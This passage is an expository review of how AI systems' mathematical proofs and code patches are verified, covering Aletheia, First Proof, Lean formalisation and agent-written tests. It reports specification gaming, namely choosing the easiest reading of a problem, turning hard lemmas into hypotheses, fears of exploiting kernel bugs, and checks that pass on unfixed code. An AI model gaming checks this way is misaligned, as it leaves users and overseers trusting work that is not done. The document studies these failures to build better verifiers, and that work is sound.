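- It put half the points on a vertical line, at plus and minus large powers of 3, and half on a horizontal line, at plus and minus large powers of 2.
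- From any point on one line, the points on the other come in mirror pairs at equal distances. Half of them therefore add no new distance, and no point has more than three quarters of *n* distances.
- A circle meets a line at most twice, so four points on a circle would have to be two from each line. By a standard theorem about chords, some power of 3 would then equal some power of 2, which is impossible.

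The proof is correct for the problem as the site stated it. But Erdős posed a version elsewhere in which no three points may lie on a line, and this construction puts half the points on one line. Aletheia identified that version and attempted it too, but its answer was wrong. Feng and colleagues count the problem as partly solved.

The error in Problem 75, about colouring infinite graphs, arose even earlier, in a 1995 paper by Erdős. That paper omits a limit on the graph's size that Erdős included in two other papers. The site copied the question faithfully, and Aletheia correctly answered it as written. The team discovered the omission only after consulting outside experts.

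A verifier checks a proof against the specification, so it will pass a sound proof of a misread problem if it misreads the problem the same way or if the specification is wrong. A formal proof checker has the same limitation. Filtering then increases the share of misreadings among the remaining answers, because an easy misreading tends to yield a valid proof that passes, while most serious attempts at the intended problem fail and end in abstention. Only 7% of the 700 problems ended in a valid answer to an unintended question, but these made up 79% of the valid answers.

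The misreadings are also partly systematic. Feng and colleagues observe that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see immediately that nobody intended it. They compare this to reward hacking. Putting the site's conventions in the prompt would probably have prevented some of these errors but wouldn't have helped with Problem 75.

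### Why accuracy falls on harder problems

Even if answers that misread the problem count as correct, 31.5% of the answers on the Erdős problems were right, compared with over 82% on the doctoral exercises and a score of 96% on the olympiad problems. Part of the difference is due to the model, because the Erdős run used a November 2025 version of Gemini that was substantially weaker than the January 2026 version used for the other two results. But accuracy would have fallen even with an equally good verifier, because it also depends on how many drafts are right before checking.

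Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier passes 95% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones, and that 10% of drafts are right. Out of 1,000 drafts, it passes 95 of the 100 right ones and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 95 of the 275 drafts that pass are right, or about 35%. The table applies the same verifier to easier and harder sets of problems.

| Drafts that are right | Drafts accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
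|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| 2% | 21.5% | 8.8% |

The 50% row is close to Aletheia's results on the doctoral exercises. The 10% row is close to the Erdős results, where Aletheia answered 30% of the problems and 31.5% of the gradable answers were technically correct. The two rows show that a single verifier could look reliable on one set of problems and unreliable on another. They don't measure Aletheia's verifier, because enough of the rates can be chosen freely to fit almost any pair of results.

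When most drafts are wrong, false acceptances matter much more than false alarms. In the 10% example, passing every right draft would raise the share of right answers only from 35% to 36%, while halving the false acceptances would raise it to 51%.

The limit on attempts matters for the same reason. If each wrong draft independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance of offering a wrong answer to a problem the model can't solve is 49% after three attempts and 89% after ten.

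Better models produce more correct drafts, so the Erdős percentages are already out of date. As *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* mentions, an OpenAI model has since disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, a far more important problem than any of the 13.

### First Proof

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on ten research questions whose solutions weren't online. Eleven mathematicians drew the questions from their own work and had already proved each result in about five pages. They posted the questions with encrypted answers in early February 2026 and released the answers on February 13. They called it an experiment rather than a benchmark because it had only ten questions and no formal grading scheme. According to Scientific American, AI systems gave confident proofs for every problem in the team's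 own trials, but only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct.

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes one run of Aletheia on each of two versions of Gemini, with no human help between the question and the final text. Both runs returned answers to the same six problems. For the other four, Aletheia reported that it had found no solution, ran out of time or, in one case, produced an answer that a final filter rejected as wrong. The filter, a fixed prompt, could also rewrite solutions judged fixable.

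| Problem | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, by majority |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | No answer | No answer |

Feng and colleagues report this as six problems solved, taking the better of the two answers to each. A user would need an expert to pick the better answer to get that result. Of the 12 answers, 9 were correct, counting the disputed one as correct. In Problem 5, run B misread the question by using an outdated meaning of a technical term, an error similar to the misreadings in the Erdős study.

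Problem 8 is to determine whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces in four-dimensional space. Five of seven experts rated run B's solution correct, and the other two, one of them a specialist in the field, considered it incomplete. None of them found an error, and they largely agreed that two steps were sketchy. One expert thought the weakest point was the extension of the smoothing from the corners of the surface to its edges. A solution counted as correct if it needed no more than a "minor revision" of the kind journals routinely request, and the experts disagreed about whether this one met that standard.

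Human reviewers also made two mistakes within a few days, and corrected both when they had more time. Before the deadline, all three experts approved run A's solution to Problem 8 after a quick reading, but a closer reading revealed gaps. The team had also guessed that run B's proof of Problem 7 was wrong, but it turned out to be right.

OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems and initially considered six likely to be correct, but later dropped Problem 2 from that list. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the corrected count as at least five (Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). These results involved more human help than Aletheia's. Staff sometimes suggested strategies worth retrying, asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts at some problems.

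The organisers had not verified anyone's claims of autonomy, so for the next round they ran the tests themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four systems, not including Aletheia, and had about 30 experts referee the anonymous solutions. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. The referees often found that solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. Aletheia's work had shown much the same faults.

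### Two proofs of Problem 7

Problem 7, which appeared as an open problem in a book by one of the organisers, is whether a certain kind of symmetry group can arise from a compact space with particular properties. Aletheia used at least ten times as much compute on it as on earlier problems. Run A's flawed proof calculates the same number in two ways, with results of 0 and ±1, and uses the contradiction to argue that no such space exists.

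The 0 depends on the rule that a space covering another exactly twice has double the other's Euler characteristic, a number that summarises a space's shape. The rule holds for spaces built from finitely many pieces but can fail for those built from infinitely many, and the proof never shows that it applies. Aletheia's verifier passed the argument anyway. The final filter classified it as fixable and rewrote it, but the error remained.

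In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Yifeng Sun later tested checkers on both runs' proofs. Three simpler checkers based on GPT-5.4 models repeatedly accepted run A's proof, including one that read it sentence by sentence. Sun's step-level agent rejected it. The agent requires a proof or a precise source for every outside result, so the doubling rule needed its own justification, independent of the surrounding argument.

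Run B's proof was one of the three valid proofs that the agent failed to verify. The unstated convention here is that the groups are linear, meaning roughly that matrices can represent them. The agent accepted the proof after Sun supplied a reference solution.

Overall, the step-level agent was no more accurate than the sentence-by-sentence checker. Both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, but they made different errors:

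| Checker | Wrong proofs accepted (of 10) | Right proofs not accepted (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Step-level agent | 0 | 3 |

The step-level agent's errors are preferable on research problems, where most drafts are likely to be wrong. But the evidence for a real difference is thin, because a checker that accepted a quarter of wrong proofs would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting ten in a row. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps, but suspects that its training had included material about First Proof.

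### What abstention saves and what it costs

Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones, because expert time is scarce. In the Erdős study, abstention cut the number of answers to read from 700 to 212. People still had to read and set aside about 15 answers for every useful one, but without abstention it could have been as many as 53. Even with abstention, the reading probably wasn't worth the effort for most of these problems, since Feng and colleagues judged that none of the new solutions would merit a research paper on its own.

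The drawback of withholding answers is harder to measure, because nobody graded the 488 that Aletheia withheld. Some may have contained a correct proof that the verifier rejected. Aletheia left more than 40% of the doctoral exercises unanswered. In First Proof, it withheld answers to Problems 4 and 6. OpenAI's model appears to have solved both, and researchers at the software company Cursor obtained an autonomous solution to Problem 6. It is unclear whether Aletheia never found a proof for these problems or found one and discarded it.

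A system can also publish every answer and mark the ones it rates as likely to be correct, which is roughly what OpenAI did. Five of the six attempts that OpenAI initially called likely to be correct are still considered correct, about the same accuracy as Aletheia's individual answers. Readers could concentrate on those six and still look through the other four for useful ideas. That is manageable with ten problems, but with 700, few people would read the answers the system hadn't marked.

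## Proofs checked by a computer

Experts had to read every answer Aletheia gave, and on hard problems they sometimes disagreed or changed their minds. A proof assistant removes most of that reading. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every inference against fixed rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

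Translating a proof into such a language used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took roughly 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with a proof 13 million lines long.

### How Lean accepts a proof

Here is a short theorem with a proof that fails:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := by
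  rfl
```

The first line states that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. The proof is the single command `rfl`, which works if the two sides become identical once Lean unfolds the definitions. Lean rejects it and reports that `0 + n` is not equal to `n` by definition. The reason is that Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so it can simplify *n* + 0 immediately but can't simplify 0 + *n* while *n* is unknown. An agent that reads this message can switch to induction:

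```
theorem zero_plus (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

Lean accepts this version. The case *n* = 0 is now true by definition. For *k* + 1, the proof regroups 0 + (*k* + 1) as (0 + *k*) + 1, then uses the induction hypothesis `ih` to replace 0 + *k* with *k*.

Commands like `rfl` and `induction` are small programs, called tactics, that generate a much more detailed proof. Tactics can have bugs, but nobody has to trust them, because a separate program called the kernel checks the proof they produce (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*). An agent can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, so the agent can lay out a long argument first and fill the gaps later.

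Each extra attempt at a problem the model can't solve makes it more likely that a fallible verifier like Aletheia's will pass a wrong answer, but a sound kernel will never pass one. The disadvantage is that Lean also rejects correct arguments that leave out details, as nearly every proof in a mathematics journal does.

The kernel is software too, and AI agents have become good at finding its bugs. After two reports on such bugs in August 2026, Lean began to ship with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving its theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann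 con leche*, reports that he has seen no agent try this unless asked.

### The argument for outside checkers

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that models should propose answers and sound external checkers should judge them. In the LLM-Modulo framework, a model suggests a plan, a set of critics checks it, and the harness returns any problems they find to the model. The model can also translate plans into the critics' format and help people describe the domain knowledge the critics need. Any plan that passes sound critics is correct by their rules, but the system can still fail to find a plan because the model may never propose a good one.

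Kambhampati and colleagues drew their evidence from planning puzzles. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the six models they tested, solved 356 of 600 block-stacking problems without a worked example, but none when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. Renaming does not affect conventional planning programs, so the researchers concluded that the models were recalling similar plans more than working out new ones.

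They also described experiments on graph colouring, in which connected points of a network must have different colours. GPT-4 was bad at finding colourings and no better at checking them. Its score fell when it criticised its own attempts, because it rejected correct colourings and then submitted wrong ones. In the two-rate formula, *k* was too low. By contrast, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models produced better plans for everyday domains when an external verifier pointed out their errors.

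Many researchers had expected self-criticism to work because checking an answer is often computationally easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues replied that this difference is irrelevant if a model only retrieves approximate matches from its training data. They saw no reason to expect useful criticism from a model unless that data included corrections as well as correct answers.

The stronger claim, that models can't verify, has not held up, but the weaker claim, that only a sound checker can guarantee an answer, still holds. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs, though its training on expert-graded flawed proofs fits the exception that Kambhampati and colleagues allowed. Huang and Yang's loop and Aletheia got useful verification from general models with suitable prompts. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, cite both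 as successes and use a model verifier in their own system. They add a formal checker because even experienced mathematicians misjudge proofs written in ordinary language.

### From an informal proof to a formal one

In Ju and colleagues' system, an agent called Rethlas writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and another called Archon translates it into Lean. The researchers tried the system on a question about rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication. The algebraist D. D. Anderson had asked in 2014 whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete. Both properties concern shrinking sequences of ideals, a special kind of subset, but the weak version covers only sequences whose members have nothing but zero in common.

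Rethlas first reduced the question to finding a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that lacks this property, which would show that the answer is no. It drafted three plans and made no progress on two of them. During this work, its theorem search engine, which covers about 13.6 million statements, found a 2006 result by Jensen about when rings of a suitable kind exist. That result isn't obviously related to Anderson's question, but Rethlas used it in a fourth plan, based on power series in *x*, *y* and *z* with the rule *x*² = *yz*.

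The verifier, a separate agent running GPT-5.4, goes through a proof in order. It checks that each cited theorem exists and uses its terms in the same sense as the proof. If the proof leaves an assumption unused, the verifier considers whether an argument is missing. It accepted the counterexample after Rethlas had worked for about 45 minutes.

Archon then had three phases of work:

1. It split the proof into files, wrote the statements in Lean, and put `sorry` wherever a proof belonged.
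2. A Lean agent replaced each `sorry` with a proof. When it got stuck, it sent the errors to a planning agent, which started in a fresh conversation and assigned a revised task.
3. The system confirmed that everything compiled with no `sorry` or added axiom, then tidied the code.

Ju and colleagues introduced the planning agent because the Lean agent gave up more readily when its conversation was full of failed attempts.

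Some of the gaps were small. For example, the informal proof treated the ring as the power series in *u*², *uv* and *v*², substituting *uv* for *x*, *u*² for *y* and *v*² for *z*. This respects the rule *x*² = *yz*, since (*uv*)² = *u*²*v*², but the proof never showed that different elements stay different after the substitution. Archon proved that anything the substitution turns into zero is a multiple of *x*² − *yz*, constructing the other factor one coefficient at a time.

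Archon failed more seriously on Jensen's theorem, whose proof builds a ring through an infinite succession of stages. Archon tried to skip the stages by using Zorn's lemma, which guarantees that a maximal object exists but gives no control over how to reach it. It also assumed that any set smaller than the real numbers is countable, which is the continuum hypothesis and can't be proved from the usual axioms. Later steps failed because Archon couldn't establish the size limits they needed. Archon traced these failures to the two mistakes without human help and rewrote the construction over several sessions. Lean's rejections showed only that something was wrong, so the diagnosis depended on the model's reasoning.

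The finished project has 19,448 lines and took about 80 hours. Ju and colleagues estimate that an expert writes 150 to 250 lines a day, so the same work would take an expert 78 to 130 days. Around 15,000 of the lines concern Jensen's result, which the informal proof could simply cite. Humans helped only by downloading papers from behind paywalls.

Archon had earlier formalised OpenAI's proofs of Problems 4 and 6 from First Proof, two problems that Aletheia had left unanswered. It formalised the proof of Problem 6 without help. On Problem 4 it stalled until a supervisor told it to use Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots, and it then finished that step within an hour. The API calls for both proofs cost about $1,950 in total. Ju and colleagues ruled out five of the other First Proof problems because Mathlib lacked the theory needed to work on them, so these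 successes don't show that Archon could formalise any research proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude had found together. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all of the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The release consisted of a four-page note and Lean code, with no conventional paper, as Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

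The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
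| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem against Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted it |

Lean files can run code while they compile, and malicious code could in principle interfere with a check. The checkers therefore worked on an exported copy of the proof, which can't run code.

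The statement also came from an earlier project, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. It states that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the mathematical zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

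Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check on university servers, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The release has five main theorems, which also cover the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions. Rubinstein confirmed that they depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same five statements, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

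Once the proof was certified, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they did not yet have a complete explanation they could read. Rubinstein used AI to help write a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. By 22 November the draft was 265 pages long, but it still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove outright.

### What the checker takes for granted

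Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not that it proves the statement its author intended. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that requires *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers with *n* at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, even though it can't be proved.

A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is harder to notice than a false one, which can't be proved. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of the mathematical results it released in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers concerns Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries.

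Models still often change a theorem's meaning when they translate it into formal language. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had their system translate 143 theorems from theoretical computer science. Nearly all the translations compiled, but only about 57% to 62% of them, depending on the model, preserved the original meaning. Aletheia made the same kind of error in ordinary language when it misread Erdős problems.

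The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. A person reviews a short file containing the intended statement, and Comparator confirms that the full project proves exactly that, with no hidden axioms. How much the person has to read depends mostly on what Mathlib already defines:

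| Theorem | Code needed for the statement, beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None |
| Counterexample to Anderson's question | About 30 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of essential definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines |

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026, but the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The post argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof worked. This argument is reasonable because a mistake in the definition of one group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable. However, a successful proof is weaker evidence than a careful reading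 of the definitions.

Agents can also weaken a theorem by adding assumptions. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes how Claude Code formalised a theorem about plasma under Ilin's supervision. When a lemma was difficult, the agent tended to make it a hypothesis of the main theorem instead of proving it. At one point the theorem had 42 hypotheses, most of which should have been lemmas, and the code still compiled. Listing the axioms wouldn't have revealed the problem, because hypotheses are part of the theorem's statement. If an agent can change the statement as well as the proof, giving it more attempts becomes risky again, since it may eventually reach a statement that is easy enough to prove.

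Ilin told the agent to leave a visible `sorry` instead of adding a hypothesis, and the final theorem has 12 hypotheses. Ilin also had Lean verify that all 12 can hold at once, since any statement can be proved from contradictory hypotheses. An expert reviewer still found a mismatched definition after the project was complete.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it is meant to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The formal theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper. Such differences can be harmless or even useful, as when Archon replaced a step in OpenAI's proof of Problem 4 with a simpler algebraic one. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical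 language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so little can be inferred from it about how often translations fail in practice.

Splitting a problem into parts introduces another risk, because a checker can approve every part even if together they don't answer the original question. In *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a verifier that had judged all 42 of its test cases correctly was of little use inside a larger system, because the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems and it was never given the final answer. In another failure, the model under test had set the condition to verify. Yin traces every failure in four case studies to what the verifier was given rather than to its judgment. The case studies illustrate Yin's own classification of verifiers, so this pattern may not hold more widely.

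To guard against bad splits, Turing Agent makes the agent prove that the parts together imply the whole before working on them. Lean checks that proof too. This prevents the first of Yin's failures as long as the main statement is right.

Yin also distinguishes checking the proposed answers from checking that none is missing. Suppose a model solves *x*³ = *x* and gives the solutions 0 and 1. Substituting them into the equation confirms both but doesn't reveal that −1 is also a solution. Lean would likewise accept a proof that 0 and 1 are solutions. It would reject any proof that they are the only solutions, but someone has to ask for a proof of that stronger statement. Software tests have a similar weakness, since they check only the cases someone thought to include.

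## Repairing software with generated tests

People usually report a software fault in a few sentences, without a test. A coding agent given such a report, known as an issue, has to write both a repair (a patch) and a test to show that the patch works. If it misses a case in the patch, it will probably miss the same case in the test. The patch then passes, and the agent stops with the fault still there. To make this less likely, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, had one agent write the test and another write the patch.

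### An overlooked empty list

One of their examples comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's internal `ProjectState` class takes an optional argument, `real_apps`, which it used to convert to a set (a collection without duplicates) if it wasn't one already. Because the rest of Django had begun to pass a set every time, Jerdonek proposed removing the conversion and raising an error if the argument was present but wasn't a set, in *ProjectState.\_\_init\_\_() can assume its real_apps argument is a set*.

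The agent's first patch and its revision differ, in essence, by one condition:

```
# first patch
if real_apps:
    assert isinstance(real_apps, set)

# revised patch
if real_apps is not None:
    assert isinstance(real_apps, set)
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so the first patch never checks one. An agent that had forgotten about empty lists would probably test the patch on a non-empty list, and that test would pass. The separate Test agent wrote a test that supplied an empty list and expected an error. The first patch failed this test and the revision passed. The copy of Django's code on Code Climate shows that its developers had settled on the same condition as the revision. Jerdonek filed the request as a clean-up of internal code, so this mistake would have done little harm.

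### Who writes the test and who can change it

The procedure has four steps:

1. The Test agent reads the issue and the faulty code, but never sees a patch. It writes a focused test, the exact command to run it, and a short statement of the behaviour it checks, with the evidence for that behaviour and the other readings of the issue it considered.
2. The harness runs the test on the faulty code and admits it only if it runs properly and fails. The Test agent gets five attempts. If none succeeds, the harness submits the Repair agent's first patch without any revision.
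3. The harness freezes the admitted test and runs it on the first patch. The Repair agent sees the output, up to 6,000 characters, but not the test itself, and can change only the program.
4. If the patch passes, the harness submits it at once. If not, the Repair agent can make up to five revisions, or submit a failing patch because it thinks the test is wrong. After a fifth failed revision, the harness submits the latest patch.

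Freezing the test prevents the Repair agent from weakening it so that a patch passes, but it also means nobody can correct the test if it turns out to be wrong.

The rule in step 2 excludes tests that also pass on the faulty code, which agents often run when left to themselves. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded 3,730 checks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran while working on 110 issues, then replayed each check on the original faulty code. Of the passing checks that they could compare, 46% also passed on the faulty code. In one of their examples, a date-formatting function handles regional settings wrongly, and a test that only checks whether the output is text will pass before and after any repair. In 23.8% of the runs where Xu and Wu did not intervene, the agent submitted a patch and every comparable passing check also passed on the faulty code.

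Failing on the faulty code doesn't show that a test is right, though, because a test that demands the wrong behaviour can fail there too. Tao and colleagues therefore counted a test as successful only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' repair. An agent working on an open issue can't check the second condition, because it has no official repair to run the test on.

### Paying for tests that tell patches apart

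Both agents start from Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. By the success measure above, it wrote a good test for 22.2% of the issues in the benchmark. Training it to imitate 5,000 runs by a stronger model raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8% without special training.

During reinforcement learning, the Test agent's reward is −0.2 if it finishes without a valid test and 0 if its test can't distinguish the faulty code from the developers' repair. If the test can distinguish them, the reward ranges from 0.2 to 1, depending on how well the test sorts up to eight other patches already graded using the official tests, and only perfect sorting gets 1. Sorting is measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right patches that pass and the share of wrong patches that fail. If all four right patches pass and three of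 four wrong ones fail, balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875 and the reward is 0.5.

The extra patches can expose tests that miss cases like the empty list. A test that tries only a non-empty list fails on Django's old code and passes on the official repair, so it looks successful. But it also passes on the agent's faulty first patch, so its sorting score would be lower if such a patch were among the eight.

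The Repair agent trains on feedback from one official test, which stays the same throughout a run. (Long runs by the Test agent also earn less, a detail the table leaves out along with its other rewards.)

| Repair agent's final patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid, or alters a test | 0 |
| Fails the training test | 0.1 |
| Passes the training test but fails other official tests | 0.2 |
| Passes everything after revision | 1.0 |
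| Passes everything at the first attempt | 1.5 |

The bonus for a correct first patch discourages the agent from submitting unfinished work in the expectation of feedback. Without the bonus, the share of correct first patches fell from 68.3% to 66.4%, and the final score from 72.6% to 71.4%.

### Better and worse tests for the same repairer

Tao and colleagues evaluated the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. A patch has to pass two kinds of hidden test, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and should continue to. The table gives the share of issues solved, averaged over three repair runs.

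| Source of the test | Untrained Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests, for reference | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The untrained Repair agent did worse with the untrained model's tests than with no tests, but better than with no tests when it used GPT-5.6 Sol's. Only the tests differed between these two conditions, so their quality determined whether the loop helped or hurt performance.

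A good test can help locate a fault as well as show that a patch is wrong. In one run on Sphinx, a documentation generator, the Repair agent first edited the wrong parser. The test expected the text `name (dict(str, str))` but got `str) name (dict(str,)`. This output showed that the type was being split at its comma, and the agent traced the split to a different file. It fixed the fault in two rounds but left its unnecessary first edit in place.

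### How a bad test spoils a good patch

The whole loss in this design comes from false alarms, in which a test rejects a correct first patch and the Repair agent changes it to suit the test. A test that is too lenient can't lower the score, because the harness submits a passing patch unchanged. Revising a patch that was already wrong can't lower it either.

The two-rate formula gives a rough estimate of how often the agent spoiled a correct patch. Of every 100 issues, 61.2 began with a correct patch, and the final score was 3.9 points lower. If the untrained model's tests led to no successful repairs, the agent must have spoiled 3.9 of the 61.2 correct patches, or 6%. If they led to as many repairs as the official tests did, which seems generous, it must have spoiled 12.1, or 20%. So *k*, the share of correct patches that survived, was probably between 0.80 and 0.94.

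The Repair agent's instructions warned that the test might be incomplete or wrong and allowed it to submit a patch that failed, but this evidently wasn't enough protection. The rule for running out of attempts may have made this worse, since an agent facing an impossible test can submit its fifth revision of a patch that was right to begin with. Returning to the first patch when attempts run out would limit the harm, but it would also discard good revisions that still failed part of the test, and it wouldn't help when the agent passes a wrong test.

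Training the Repair agent didn't make it more resistant to bad tests, which lowered the trained version's score by 3.7 points, almost the same as before. This may be because it trained only on official tests, so it had no reason to learn to discount test feedback. Training on generated tests led to a slightly lower final score of 70.9%, possibly because of the rewards. When a generated test is wrong, a correct patch that fails it earns 0.1, while a wrong patch that passes it earns 0.2, so the agent earns more by replacing a correct patch with a wrong one.

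Even when the feedback came from the official tests, and so was as reliable as the benchmark itself, the agents failed to repair most of their wrong patches. These tests never reject a patch that the benchmark would count as correct, so *k* is 1 and the entire gain comes from repairs. The untrained agent repaired about 21% of its wrong patches, the trained agent 29%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 44%. Sol's score rose from 81.5% to 89.7%.

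### What the separation contributes

The trained pair reached 72.6%, 4.3 points above the trained Repair agent alone, but it also used more compute. Revision added an average of only 13 turns in the 120 runs that needed it, but writing the test could take up to 60 more turns per issue. Tao and colleagues did not give the lone Repair agent the same amount of compute to try more patches, so it might have gained some of the 4.3 points without any tests. This objection applies less to the comparison between good and bad tests, because both conditions included writing a test and allowed the same number of revisions.

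It is also unclear how much keeping the two agents apart helps, because Tao and colleagues varied who wrote the test but always hid the patch from the writer. They point out that the two agents can still misread an issue in the same way. But the test writer can't copy an assumption from a patch it never sees.

Xu and Wu's replays suggest that this guarantee is useful. Of the checks that failed on the faulty code and passed on the agent's patch, 26.9% failed on the developers' repair because they depended on details of the agent's own solution. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote these checks too, but when it worked as a separate test writer, it produced a test that passed on the developers' repair for 87.8% of issues. The comparison is rough because Xu and Wu counted every check the agent ran, including throwaway ones, and half of their issues came from another benchmark.

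A single focused test may also cover too little. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, generated tests added 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, they added only 0.7, while official tests added 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller on Pro because its issues involve more separate behaviours. The median Pro issue has three official tests that fail before the repair and must pass after it, compared with one in Verified. Results also vary by programming language. After training only on Python, the Test agent succeeded on 66.7% of issues in Rust but 2.4% in Java.

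### Running the test with and without the patch

Having one agent review its own patch more carefully would take less compute. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, using Qwen3-Coder-30B on the same 500 issues. After each submission, they prompted the agent to assume that its patch was wrong and act as a hostile reviewer, for up to three passes. Between 78% and 85% of these passes changed no code.

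| Procedure | Issues solved | Agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.8% | 41,332 |
| Repeated self-review | 36.8% | 189,371 |
| Eight attempts | 46.8% | 275,943 |
| Differential verification | 52.8% | 132,697 |
| The same, without the run on reverted code | 47.4% | about 157,600 |

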